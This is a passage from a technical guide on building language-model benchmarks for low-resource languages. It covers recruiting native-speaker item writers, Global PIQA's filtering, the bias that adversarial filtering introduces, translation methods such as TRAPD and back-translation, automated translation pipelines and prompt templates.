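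The first drawback is copyright, which forced Son and colleagues to remove many questions on Korean language, medicine and finance. The removals left gaps in areas where a hospital or bank would want evidence of a model's ability. A team should ask exam boards for permission before deciding which subjects to cover.

Exam questions taken from the web can also contain errors or overlap with models' training data. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to check KMMLU, whose questions came from websites, and it flagged 7.66% as faulty. Some of these questions included the answer, which inflated scores. Another 5.36% of the test questions were duplicates, and 1.88% matched text in a large web collection used to train models. Son and colleagues had found that models could rarely continue the questions word for word, which is compatible with this overlap because a model can be trained on a text without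 memorising it.

To reduce these problems, Hong and colleagues built a second benchmark, KMMLU-Pro, from official government files. Its 2,822 questions come from the most recent exams, and the team found none of them in the same web collection. They plan to replace the questions every year. This limits contamination, but scores from different years will not be strictly comparable, because the exams may differ in difficulty.

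Coverage is the hardest problem to fix. Multiple-choice exams use formal language and leave out writing and conversation, which people most often want from a chatbot. Some languages have few exams because schools teach in another language. Still, more material exists than earlier benchmarks suggested. Romanou and colleagues found questions in 32 African languages for the 2026 set, and about 78% of the whole set was previously unpublished.

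### A selection table for an invented language

The Kelmari language and all the details here are invented to show how the choices fit together. Kelmari has two million speakers and two dialects, coastal and highland. Schools teach in Kelmari up to the age of 16. The health ministry wants a model that can answer written questions from the public, and it also wants to know how far model performance in Kelmari lags behind performance in other languages.

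| Task | What the score should show | Source | Type | Variety and register | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Whether the model understands patients and knows local services | Native speakers write new items, guided by anonymised hotline requests | Local | Both dialects, conversational | 1,000 (500 per dialect) |
| Writing replies | Whether patients find the answers clear and useful | Native speakers write the requests and compare the models' replies | Local | Both dialects, conversational | 200 |
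| School exams | General knowledge as taught in the country | Exam board's files from the last two years, with permission | Local | Standard, formal | 600 |
| Reading comprehension | The gap between Kelmari and other languages | Existing human translation, which native speakers check again | Parallel | Standard, formal | 500 |
| Translated MMLU | Rejected: too much American content and no bearing on the ministry's decision | – | Parallel | – | 0 |
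| Sentiment analysis | Rejected: a dataset exists, but the ministry has no use for the score | – | Local | – | 0 |

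## Recruiting native speakers and writing new items

The plan for Kelmari includes 1,000 new health questions in conversational language. Most native speakers have never written a test question, so the team has to find suitable people, train them and give them a reason to work carefully.

### Where to find contributors

Four recent projects take different approaches to recruitment. Hupkes and Bogoychev's *MultiLoKo* (2025) used commercial vendors to collect 500 questions about local knowledge in each of 31 languages. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark on Indian culture created by 261 subject experts. Küpers's *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a planned test of translation into two Namibian languages, with two professional translators and about 40 volunteers. *Global PIQA* offered researchers authorship of the resulting paper.

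| Contributors | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor staff | Hupkes and Bogoychev | Many languages on one schedule | The vendor may have nobody for a small language |
| Subject experts | OpenAI | Deep knowledge of law, literature or food | Questions may be too specialised for ordinary users |
| Researchers who become authors | *Global PIQA* | They know what a benchmark is for and want it to be good | Few speakers outside universities take part |
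| Community volunteers | Küpers | Many ordinary speakers at low cost | Volunteers may not be typical of the community |

*Global PIQA* offered contributors authorship because its organisers believe paid outsiders have little incentive to write good items. They did not test this, and a project can offer both pay and authorship. One Javanese contributor hired five writers through the website Prolific at £8 an hour, well above Indonesia's minimum wage, and then reviewed all 120 items.

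The organisers posted announcements on social media, a linguistics mailing list and Masakhane, a network for research on African languages. They also wrote directly to researchers who had worked on particular languages and asked contributors to suggest other people. Groups had from late June to 15 September 2025 to write at least 100 items, a minimum low enough not to put people off. Speakers of languages not yet covered could have more time.

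Some languages have too few native speakers to write new items. For Hawaiian, second-language speakers wrote the items and native speakers checked them.

Authorship can also cause legal trouble. An earlier version of the paper had co-authors at institutions on a US sanctions list. When the main machine-learning venues clarified their rules, the paper could no longer be peer reviewed with those co-authors, so the organisers removed them and their data and redid the work.

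### Training, pay and credit

A written guide with good and bad examples helps, but writers learn more from comments on their own items. Contributors to *Global PIQA* could send in a few items for feedback long before the deadline, and the organisers held question-and-answer meetings at hours that suited different time zones. The organisers also helped contributors improve weak datasets, and rejected a dataset mainly when its contributors stopped responding or refused necessary changes.

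Pay should cover checking as well as writing. If an item takes 10 minutes to write and two checkers need 5 minutes each, the 1,000 Kelmari questions would take about 333 hours, or about £2,700 at the Javanese rate. Hourly pay is safer than a fee per item, which rewards speed. Specialists cost more, and Küpers pays the two translators the market rate for professional translation in Namibia.

Küpers also lists both translators, Kaarina Shoozi and Elizabeth Hamukwaya, as authors of the dataset, while volunteers can decide whether to be named. *Global PIQA* names its authors but does not show which language each one worked on, because some did not want requests from every other project that needs a speaker of their language.

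### A few experts or many speakers

Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama are the two written standards of Oshiwambo, a group of closely related languages with over a million speakers in northern Namibia and southern Angola. Küpers found no published translation benchmark for either and plans to release one at the end of 2026. Two translators write reference translations of 600 English items without seeing any machine output. Native speakers then rate the models' translations of 50 items, scoring each one from 1 to 5 for meaning and again for naturalness.

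Küpers plans to have 5 to 10 volunteers rate each item in each language, rather than one or two people with academic credentials. The volunteers come from a community of about 40 people who already support Ongiini, an AI assistant on WhatsApp. With more raters, the average depends less on one person's taste. If the raters' errors are independent, the random error in the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters, so the average of eight raters has about 35% of the random error of a single rater. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the raters share, and supporters of one project may well share some.

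Küpers acknowledges this and plans several safeguards:

- Raters do not know which system produced a translation, and they see the translations in random order.
- Each session includes 5 to 10 translations that are known to be good or bad, which helps to identify careless raters.
- The published results will summarise the raters' ages, regions and professions.
- One or two outside academics will rate items too, if the project can find them.

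Hiding the system names stops raters from favouring a particular company. The volunteers may still be unrepresentative of Oshiwambo speakers, since people who use an AI assistant may be younger or more used to English than other speakers.

Still, the larger group seems better for judging naturalness, which any fluent speaker can do. Technical content needs expert review, so in the Kelmari project a nurse or doctor should check that the answer keys are medically correct, while ordinary speakers of both dialects check the wording.

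### Consent and ownership

Before they start, contributors should know what the team will publish, under what licence, and how they can withdraw. The Algerian and Moroccan Arabic items in *Global PIQA* came from unpaid volunteers who gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. The group that gathered these items collected no information that could identify the volunteers.

People whose words inspire items need protection too. A Peruvian group adapted sentences they had heard from family and friends, and replaced the names with general descriptions. Küpers plans to base 180 of the 600 items on messages to the WhatsApp assistant. The project removes names, phone numbers and addresses before anyone reads the messages, then rewrites the messages in plain English. It takes no more than three items from any one user.

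The users accepted a privacy policy that allows anonymous use of their data to improve the assistant. It is debatable whether this covers a public benchmark, so asking them for permission would be safer. The Kelmari ministry would have the same problem if it used its hotline requests.

Küpers chose a licence that allows any use of the data, including commercial use, as long as the user credits the source. The aim is to stop companies from using work on small languages without acknowledgement. However, the licence gives the community no say in who uses the data.

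*Global PIQA* forbids training on its items, but outsiders can rarely check what a company trains on. A community that wants more control could keep some items private and test models itself. Hupkes and Bogoychev withhold half their questions and have an outside provider score the models, though they do this to prevent contamination. Communities may also prefer not to take part, and *Global PIQA* advises researchers to ask them first.

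### How 146 groups wrote Global PIQA

For *Global PIQA*, 146 groups of authors wrote the part with different items in each language. Each item has a prompt and two possible solutions, one of them correct. In their guidelines, the organisers asked for solutions that depended on the physical properties of objects and that an average native speaker would know. Many groups sent in items about customs or general knowledge, so the organisers widened the scope to all kinds of common sense.

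The guidelines encouraged writers to include local foods, objects, traditions and folklore, and to mix short and long items. Writers had to make the two solutions as similar as possible while keeping one clearly right and the other clearly wrong. The wrong solution, or distractor, could not be so absurd that anyone would reject it at once.

Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted their items entirely by hand, and 92 had several native speakers check each item. Some groups took ideas from recipe blogs, repair guides and question forums. One group read its items aloud to parents and grandparents to check whether the items sounded like everyday speech.

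Some groups did translate items. One adapted reasoning questions from English and Hindi textbooks and translated them into 12 languages, including Bhojpuri, Dhundhari and Nagamese. Only 16–17% of the items in the final sets for these three languages are culturally specific, compared with 59.9% across all languages. The origin of items in smaller languages is therefore worth checking, even in a benchmark known for native authoring.

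The organisers could not read most of the languages, so they relied on English translations to turn about 31,000 submitted items into the final set:

1. They machine-translated about 20 items from each dataset to look for serious problems, and asked for more local content where it was missing.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated all the items into English. One organiser read them and removed about 2,000, such as logic puzzles and very easy questions. In two datasets, many of the answer keys were reversed, and the authors corrected them.
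3. The organisers removed items whose two solutions differed in length by more than about 25 English characters. They adjusted for the fact that some scripts take up more computer storage than others. This filter removed about 1,600 items.
4. They removed items that shared more than half their distinctive words with another item, which took out about 1,200 more. They skipped any filter that would have left a language with fewer than 100 items.
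5. They chose 100 items per language, taking culturally specific ones first and, within each group, preferring items written without a language model.
6. For 126 of the 136 varieties, the authors checked the chosen items and corrected the English translations.

The length filter matters because some tests compare the probability a model assigns to each solution, and longer texts tend to be less probable. Length can also reveal the correct solution if writers describe it in more detail.

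Authors changed 7.3% of the items in the original language during the last check. Many changes were small, with an average of 21 characters per changed item, and they included corrections to typing errors and wrong answer keys. In Malayalam, however, the authors replaced 22 items that made no sense. Earlier checks by native speakers had missed these problems, so a final review is worth the time even for experienced groups.

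English translations help organisers notice obvious mistakes but can't replace someone who reads the language. Mix-ups happen easily in projects with many languages. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a set of 70 questions in 32 languages, had native speakers proofread its translations, yet its paper prints a Danish sentence as an example of Dutch.

The selection in step 5 raised the share of culturally specific items from 40.8% to 59.9%. An item counted as culturally specific if it contained a local word with no good English equivalent, concerned a tradition or saying, or had an answer that probably varied by region. Many such items mention a local dish or festival, but a model can work out the answer without knowing anything about that dish or festival. The 59.9% figure therefore overstates how much of the test requires local knowledge.

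### Drafts from language models

Sixteen groups had a language model write first drafts, and two of them reported how many they kept. An Indonesian group asked GPT-4o for items on subjects such as farming, fishing and weddings. It kept 228 items, or 14.6%, which implies about 1,560 drafts. A Japanese group kept 66 of 300 new items from ChatGPT (22.0%) and 35 of 145 items that ChatGPT adapted from English to Japan (24%).

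Other groups had similar complaints. Tamil speakers found the drafts generic, obvious or culturally wrong, and a Dutch group reported that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did not understand the task well enough to write items that were suitable without heavy editing. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The Indonesian figure includes drafts that the group removed for being too similar to others, so not every discarded item was wrong.

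At these rates, drafting with a model may save little time. If reviewing a draft takes two minutes, each accepted item requires about 14 minutes of review in the Indonesian case and 9 in the Japanese one, plus editing. A native speaker could write an item in about that time. Models are also likely to write questions they can already answer, which could make the test too easy for them. It is safer to ask a model for a list of topics and have people write the items, as a few groups did.

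### Questions from local Wikipedia pages

Hupkes and Bogoychev wanted questions about facts that are well known in one place and little known elsewhere. For each language, they took the 6,000 Wikipedia pages with the most visits between 2016 and 2021 and cut out passages of about 3,000 characters. Annotators rated each topic from 1, for something like a local radio station, to 5, for a world-famous person such as Cristiano Ronaldo. The team dropped topics rated above 3, the level for people and events known throughout one country but hardly abroad. (An appendix to the paper gives the rule the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

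Native speakers then wrote questions about the passages, beginning with a pilot of 50 in each language. In some languages, the great majority of the pilot questions unexpectedly required numerical reasoning, although the benchmark was supposed to test knowledge. The team limited numerical questions to 10% and asked writers to avoid yes-or-no questions before ordering 500 more per language.

The writers had to follow these rules:

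- The question has one short answer that a program can compare with the key.
- Answering it from the passage requires information from more than one sentence.
- It makes sense without the passage. "How many TV shows did the person in this article produce?" fails this test.
- The answer will not change. "How many medals has Sifan Hassan won?" needs a period, such as 2018 to 2022, because the Dutch runner may win more.

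Each writer also explained how they reached the answer. Native speakers from a different company then reviewed the questions, which is sensible because a vendor has little reason to report faults in its own work. The reviewers fixed small faults themselves, for example by adding a date or another acceptable spelling of a name, and the team replaced or discarded questions with larger faults.

Finally, two more people answered each question with the passage in front of them, before seeing the answer key. If an answer differed from the key only in form, such as "4" instead of "four", they added it to the key. If either person thought the key was wrong or the question ambiguous, the team discarded the question.

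This last step catches unclear questions well. It is worse at catching errors in Wikipedia, because both people read the same passage as the writer and will probably repeat its mistakes. The method also needs a Wikipedia with thousands of pages on local subjects, which many low-resource languages don't have. A team working on such a language could take its passages from newspapers, radio transcripts or schoolbooks, or let writers rely on what they know, as most groups in *Global PIQA* did.

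### Turning a weak item into a good one

*Global PIQA* gives a question about heating water as an example of what its organisers removed. The table starts with that question and improves it in three invented steps for a Vietnamese benchmark. The items would be written in Vietnamese but are shown here in English.

| Prompt | Correct solution | Distractor | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| When you heat water, it becomes … | hot | cold | Far too easy, and the same everywhere |
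| To soften dry rice paper for fresh spring rolls, you … | dip it in water | set fire to it | The distractor is absurd |
| To soften dry rice paper for fresh spring rolls, you … | dip it briefly in lukewarm water until it is soft enough to roll | fry it in oil | The correct solution is 51 characters longer |
| To soften dry rice paper for fresh spring rolls, you … | dip it in water for a few seconds | dip it in water for half an hour | None so far |

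In the last version, the solutions have almost the same words and length. Choosing between them requires knowing that rice paper falls apart if it stays in water too long, which people who make the rolls learn quickly. Two other speakers should still answer the item without seeing the answer key. If one of them knows a kind of rice paper that needs long soaking, the writer has to revise the item again.

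### Expert questions and filtering against models

IndQA has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Odia, Punjabi and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Its question writers include journalists, a dictionary editor, a chess grandmaster and a Telugu screenwriter. They wrote open-ended questions on ten subjects, from food to law, and added an English translation and an ideal answer to each. Other experts reviewed the material, and the writers revised it until it was approved.

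Each question has a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets the first and last, it scores 7 out of 10. Rubrics allow much richer questions than multiple choice, but experts have to spend time writing one for every question.

To keep the test difficult, OpenAI tried the questions on its strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This method, called adversarial filtering, distorts comparisons between models.

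Suppose that models A and B are equally good and each answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, but not always the same ones. If a team keeps only the 40 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% on them. If B's successes are unrelated to A's, B will get about 24 of the 40 right, or 60%, so the two models will appear to be 60 points apart.

The effect is smaller in a real benchmark, because models often fail on the same questions and may answer differently on a second attempt. OpenAI also used several models to filter IndQA's questions, so the selection didn't depend on any one model. But the bias is still in the same direction, and OpenAI warns that the filtering could put all its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models.

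The filtering can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI plans to use IndQA mainly to track improvement within a family of models. It used GPT-4o to help select the questions, so GPT-4o's score is lower than it would have been on an unfiltered set. A later model not used in the selection would look like an improvement even if it were no better.

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of faulty questions, because models "fail" those more often. If 50 of 1,000 drafts have a wrong answer key, and the models fail 40% of the sound questions and 90% of the faulty ones, 380 sound and 45 faulty questions remain. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to almost 11%. Native speakers should therefore check the answer keys again after the filtering.

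Milder filters do less damage. An Estonian group in *Global PIQA* tried its items on six randomly chosen models and dropped or rewrote only the items that all six answered correctly. A team that needs hard questions can filter with models from several companies and leave those models out of the ranking. It can also publish scores on a random sample of the unfiltered questions to show how much the filter changed the results. The Kelmari ministry should not filter by difficulty at all, because patients also ask easy questions and the ministry needs to know how often a model answers them correctly.

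## Translating existing items

The Kelmari plan also includes 500 reading questions translated from English, and native speakers have to check the translation again. Teams that make or inherit such a translation can draw on decades of experience with school tests and opinion surveys, where a bad translation spoils comparisons between countries.

### Two translators and a reviewer

In double translation, two people translate the same item independently, and a third reconciles the two versions. Hambleton, in *Adapting Achievement Tests into Multiple Languages for International Assessments*, prefers this to a single translation because it exposes misreadings and personal habits, such as always making the correct option a little longer than the wrong ones.

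In 2000, PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, prepared equivalent English and French versions and encouraged each country to make one translation from each. Translators learned how much freedom they had by comparing the two versions. Many countries where French is the more familiar second language preferred to work from the French. A French source version could also help benchmark teams in parts of Africa.

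Survey researchers have built double translation into a team method called TRAPD. Behr et al. (2020), in *Documenting Survey Translation*, describe its five parts:

1. Translation: two translators work independently.
2. Review: a reviewer meets the translators to reconcile their versions.
3. Adjudication: someone makes the final decisions.
4. Pretesting: members of the target population try the questions.
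5. Documentation: the team records problems and decisions at every stage.

*Translation*, a chapter of the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), recommends that translators attend the review meeting because they already know where the difficulties are. Discussing the versions aloud also exposes words that are too formal for speech. If two full translations cost too much, each translator can translate part of the text, with some overlap.

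The team approach is probably more expensive than others when it involves two full translations, although Mohler and colleagues say it is not. At 10 minutes an item, a second translation of 500 items adds about 83 hours, and a shorter review meeting is unlikely to save that much time.

The cheaper alternative is to translate each item once and have the translation reviewed, ideally by someone who reads it before the original. Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation translates its Hebrew college admission tests into five languages. Its reviewers first read the translation alone to check that the question is clear, has a single best answer and doesn't give that answer away through its grammar. They then compare it with the Hebrew. A reviewer who reads the original first knows what the translation should mean and may not notice that it is unclear.

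Even careful reviewers can miss problems that appear when people take the test. The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) therefore devote four of their 18 guidelines to confirming that a translated test works. In an example from Hambleton, the translators of an American mathematics test into Chinese saw nothing wrong with questions such as estimating the product of 98 and 11, but Chinese pupils did unusually badly on them because their schools did not teach estimation. Trials with as few as 50 people per language can reveal serious translation faults. A benchmark team can run a smaller trial by having a few native speakers answer the items without seeing the English or the answer key.

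### Why back-translation is not enough

In back-translation, someone translates the finished text back into the original language, and the team compares the result with the original. This appeals to organisers who cannot read the target language, and it can catch serious changes of meaning. For many years, the French version of a well-known personality test had "I prefer to be myself" where the English had "I prefer to be by myself". A back-translation would probably have exposed the mistake.

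Unnatural wording is much harder to catch with back-translation. A word-for-word translation of an English phrase tends to turn back into the same phrase, while a natural translation may come back in different words and look like an error, so the comparison can favour translationese. Hambleton gives the example of "hamburger" and "sales tax", which are hard to translate into Chinese. If the translator leaves them in English, the back-translation matches the original perfectly, even if Chinese readers do not understand the terms. A good back-translator may also guess the intended meaning of a clumsy sentence and write it in fluent English.

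Behr compared back-translation with checks by native speakers in *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017). Back-translation found some problems but missed many others and raised many false alarms. When more people repeated the comparison of the English versions, they did not consistently notice the same flaws. The study used material from a 2012 European survey, so its results may not carry over exactly to test items, but the reasons for the failures apply to any text.

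Behr and Hanke (2019) warn especially against using back-translation as the only check, and Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend it.

### More than the meaning has to survive

A fluent, roughly accurate translation can still ruin a test item. The table shows some ways this happens. The examples for units and option order are invented.

| What must survive | Example of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
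| One correct option | A genetics question has the options R, rr, Rr and RR, and the target script has no capital letters | Three of the options become identical |
| Plausible distractors | A Ukrainian verb has a neuter ending, and only one of the two options is neuter | The grammar gives away the answer |
| Numbers | "Only I", where I is a Roman numeral, becomes "Only me" | The option no longer refers to statement I |
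| Units | 32 °F becomes 32 °C | The freezing point of water becomes a hot day |
| Option order | The translator puts four dates in order, but the key still says C | Correct replies count as wrong |
| Negation | "All of the following except" loses the word "except" | The key marks the one false option as correct |
| Difficulty | Translators simplify the language of a mathematics test by one school grade | The country's results are no longer comparable |
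| Links between context and question | The context ends with "We", and the correct option begins "then we see" | The right answer looks ungrammatical |

The genetics and negation examples come from an audit by NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). Hambleton reports the simplified mathematics test. The other real examples are from Ukrainian benchmarks examined in *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026).

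Translation can add grammatical clues to items from WinoGrande, an English test in which a model decides which of two nouns fits a gap. In one item, people worry that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, but one of the two "was not ruined". English "was" fits both nouns. The older Ukrainian translation uses the neuter verb *bulo*, which agrees with the word for bed but not with the word for blanket, which is feminine.

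Yukhymenko and colleagues replaced the verb with a form that lists all its possible endings in brackets. But they left the participle as *zipsovano*, which goes only with *bulo*, so a clue remains. The brackets also look odd in an everyday sentence. A native speaker could try rewriting the sentence in the present or future tense, where Ukrainian verbs do not show gender.

Language models sometimes correct errors in an item while translating it, so the translation and the English are no longer parallel. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found a programming task that asks for a "dictionary" although its solution needs a list, and a model may translate the word as "list" without flagging the change. It is safer to report the error, correct the English and update every language.

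Changing the source text before translating it can also prevent problems. In *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) translated templates from which a program generates puzzles. English can usually form a plural by adding "s", but many languages can't, so they first changed phrases such as "3 tigers" to "tiger: 3". They left out 10 of the 104 tasks, including one that involved turning one word into another by changing a single letter at a time, because those tasks depended on English.

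### How Global PIQA made its parallel items

The parallel part of *Global PIQA* is a large-scale example of post-editing. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions about everyday objects, time, space and counting, each with four options. They used complete questions rather than unfinished sentences because word order varies between languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the first 50 questions into each language, and Gemini 3.0 Flash translated the rest.

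The organisers had the model translate the question and each option separately, because when it translated them together it sometimes changed wrong options into correct ones, which could leave an item with several right answers. Separate translation caused other errors. An option's grammatical gender might not match the question, or a year might appear in digits in one place and in words in another.

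Native speakers then corrected the drafts in spreadsheets, with at least one reviewing each translation. They checked that each text had the right meaning and sounded natural, and that the option marked as correct was still the only correct one.

The organisers measured the corrections by edit distance, the number of single characters that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. On average, the correctors changed 12.9% of the characters, but three Nigerian languages needed far more work:

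| Language | Average characters changed per item |
|---|---|
| All languages | 24.9 |
| Urhobo | 131.6 |
| Idoma | 209.0 |
| Ekpeye | 273.7 |

Models also do badly on the finished test in these languages. In Idoma, the best model answered 37% of the questions correctly, while guessing would get 25%. So the machine drafts were least useful in the languages that models handle worst, and post-editing there must often have been close to translating from scratch.

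Some questions had no good equivalent. The Urhobo contributor reported that the language has words for only three colours, red, white and black, and adapted loanwords for blue and yellow. One question depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. The organisers removed that question from every language, along with five others that were ambiguous in English or became so in translation, leaving 103 questions.

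Ekpeye has no terms for north, south, east and west, so its version omits two more questions and has 101. Omitting them changes a model's Ekpeye score by less than 2 percentage points. Anyone who needs an exact comparison can exclude the same two questions from the other versions.

### Automated pipelines

Yukhymenko and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT published a translation pipeline in February 2026 that needs almost no human work. They used it to translate four English tests, including MMLU and WinoGrande, into Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Slovak, Romanian, Lithuanian, Estonian, Turkish and Greek. Two of the pipeline's several methods worked best.

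In Universal Self-Improvement (USI), a model writes several translations of an item and then combines their best parts into a new one. With five drafts, this takes six calls to the model. In Translation Ranking (T-RANK), the model also writes five drafts, but a judge model then ranks them in five rounds. Each draft appears once in every position, because judge models tend to favour some positions. The judge then corrects the winner with the other drafts in view, for a total of 11 calls. Rotating the drafts did not remove the bias completely. Drafts that started in second place had an average rank of 2.06, whereas an unbiased judge would give every position an average of about 3.

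To evaluate the results, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare their MMLU translations with those in Global MMLU:

| Language | Method | New translation better | Draw | Global MMLU better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | T-RANK | 62% | 23% | 14% |
| Romanian | T-RANK | 60% | 22% | 19% |
| Lithuanian | USI | 53% | 23% | 25% |

The new translations are probably better overall, but the evaluation relied on a judge model, automatic metrics and the scores of other models, not on ratings by native speakers. One published example of a good translation has an option that reads roughly "she finishes the jump over the bar and takes away her routine". Models also scored higher on an older professional translation of WinoGrande into Bulgarian than on the new one. All eight languages have a fair amount of digital text, so the results provide little evidence about languages such as Ekpeye.

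The pipeline that NVIDIA and AI4Bharat published in October 2026 includes native speakers. They used it to translate tests of science, mathematics, programming and chat, and evaluated models on the mathematics test in twelve Indian languages. It works as follows:

1. For each benchmark, people refine the instructions for translating, judging and correcting until the common errors in a small sample disappear.
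2. A model translates each item as a whole, and a program checks that all the parts are present and the options are in the right order.
3. A judge model marks errors and gives the translation a score. Items with at least 98 out of 100 pass, which 89.8% did at the first attempt.
4. A model corrects the marked passages in the remaining items, and the judge scores them again. This time 48.5% passed.
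5. Native speakers review all the items that still fail and a random 20% of those that passed.

Correction reduced the number of items in which the judge found major or critical errors from 1,721 to 170. But the native speakers considered only 73.1% of the accepted items valid, even though the judge had given each one at least 98 points. Of the items the judge rejected twice, 45.2% needed no changes. The remaining errors included mistranslations, missing or repeated content, and English terms that the model had left untranslated or just spelled in the local script.

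The released benchmark includes the native speakers' corrections, but they reviewed only a fifth of the accepted items. About 95% of all items were accepted. If the unreviewed ones are as faulty as the reviewed sample (26.9%), roughly a fifth of the whole benchmark is still flawed (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.269 ≈ 0.20). By the definition used here, the benchmark is still machine-made. Quality also varies greatly by language, with reviewers judging 95.9% of items valid in Nepali but only 49.2% in Urdu and 46.6% in Tamil.

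This is also a reason to be cautious about the Ukrainian, Romanian and Lithuanian results above, which rest on a judge model's assessments. Such pipelines are useful for producing drafts, but a native speaker is still needed even when the judge gives a high score. The languages that most need a human check may not get one. Dobler and colleagues had two native speakers rate every sample in ten languages, including German and Japanese, but had no native speakers check Bengali, Telugu or Swahili.

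Both automated pipelines translate the question and its options together, while *Global PIQA* translated them separately. Translating them together helps the grammar match, but the model may turn wrong options into right ones. Separate translation is reasonable if native speakers will correct every item, because it keeps the wrong options wrong and the speakers can fix the grammar. Otherwise, it seems better to translate the whole item at once, tell the model to keep wrong options wrong, and check whether it has made any of them right.

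### Post-editors and fluent drafts

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees. Someone who translates from scratch has to decide how to express an idea, while a post-editor sees a finished sentence and may only check whether it is acceptable. If it reads well, the editor may leave it alone even though a native speaker would never have put it that way.

A fluent translation can also hide errors of meaning. Yukhymenko and colleagues found a Ukrainian MMLU question about an animal with a long lifespan that used "life cycle" instead of "lifespan". The phrase sounds normal in a biology question, so an editor could easily miss the error. But a life cycle consists of stages such as egg and larva, while the question is about how long the animal lives.

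Some contributors to *Global PIQA* changed the English source to match the machine translation. This is weak evidence of anchoring, because they may have misunderstood the task. Neither *Global PIQA* nor the Indian project measured the effect directly, for example by comparing post-edited items with fresh translations.

The share of items that reviewers edit is not enough to judge the quality of the drafts. In the Indian project, reviewers changed 82.0% of the items they reviewed in Punjabi and 35.2% in Odia. In Nepali they changed 60.3%, although they considered nearly all the items valid. A low share can mean that the drafts were good, or that the reviewers were tired or easily satisfied.

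A team can test its editors by planting errors in some drafts. If an editor corrects 24 of 30 planted errors, about a fifth of similar errors will probably get through. To test for unnatural wording, the team can have one person translate 50 items from scratch while another post-edits drafts of the same 50. A third native speaker then chooses the more natural version of each item without knowing how either was produced.

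It also helps if the final reader sees only the target-language text, as in the Israeli reviews. Where the drafts are as poor as the Ekpeye ones, translating from scratch may take no longer and avoids the problem.

### Detecting undisclosed machine translation

A translator hired to work from scratch may secretly correct a machine translation instead. This is especially harmful in double translation. If both translators use the same program, they may hand in the same mistake, and the reviewer will take their agreement as a sign that the wording is right.

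An absurd error, such as the bird in the Icelandic list of countries, can reveal that a translator used machine translation, but careful editing will remove most such errors. A more systematic check is to compare each translation with machine output. Before hiring anyone, the team runs the items through several common translation programs and language models and saves the results. When a translation arrives, the team calculates its edit distance from each saved version.

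If one translator's text differs from a particular program's output by 5% of its characters on average, and another translator's differs by 40%, the first translator probably used that program. There is no universal threshold, but the openly post-edited text in *Global PIQA* differed from its drafts by 12.9% on average. The comparison should focus on long sentences, because short ones often have only one obvious translation. A sample translated under supervision shows how much similarity to expect by chance in that language.

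The team can also search the translations for text left over from a conversation with a language model. *Global PIQA* looked for stray brackets and asterisks, and for any string of more than 20 characters from the translation instructions. It did this to clean up known machine translations, but the same search works on a hired translator's files.

None of these signs is proof, so the team should talk to the translator before drawing conclusions. Someone who worked from scratch can usually explain why they chose one word over another, and the notes that TRAPD requires make this easier. Mohler and colleagues suggest checking the first 10% of a new translator's work, which leaves time to change the instructions or hire someone else. The contract should state whether machine drafts are allowed. If they are, the translator should name the program and hand in the uncorrected drafts so the team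 can see what changed.

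## Translating instructions and scoring answers

A model's score depends on the prompt template around each item and on the program that extracts the answer from the reply. If the instructions are unclear or the program cannot find the answer, the model loses points even on items that native speakers have checked.

### Writing a template in the target language

The sentiment template in the Burmese benchmark begins with an explanation of sentiment, followed by an instruction to answer in one word: positive, negative or neutral. Translating such instructions involves choices that do not arise with the benchmark items.

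The labels need names that speakers understand. The Burmese word for "toxicity" normally means poison. Aung and colleagues put the English word after it in brackets and define both labels. The team also has to decide which replies count. A model may write "positive" in English, use a Burmese synonym, or answer A when the options have Burmese letters. Each reply shows that the model understood the text, but a strict scoring program will mark it wrong.

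Templates also contain gaps that a program fills in. The Burmese causal reasoning template has a gap mid-sentence for the word "cause" or "effect". In a language with case endings, the inserted word may need a different form from the one in the word list. Writing two complete templates, one for each word, is safer.

Register also affects the replies. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that chat models answering in Japanese often add the verb *desu* ("is"), even when the instructions ask for the answer alone, because an incomplete sentence is impolite. A team with formal templates, like the Burmese ones, can try an informal version on part of the test.

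Many tests limit the length of a reply, and the same limit allows fewer words in some languages than in others. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, counted how many tokens, or pieces of text, several models need per word. English took about 1.3 tokens per word in every model, but Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia written in Cyrillic, took 3.8 in YandexGPT-5-Lite and 7.8 in the older GPT-2. Aung and colleagues allow 32 tokens for the reply in five of their seven tasks. That is enough for about 24 words of English but only four to eight words of Bashkir, so a polite opening phrase could use up the limit before the model gives its answer.

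Example answers in the prompt can show a model the required format. Hupkes and Bogoychev gave five examples to base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and none to chat models. The base versions did much better on the same questions:

| Model | Base version, five examples | Chat version, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | 27.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.6% | 10.1% |
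| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7% | 2.5% |

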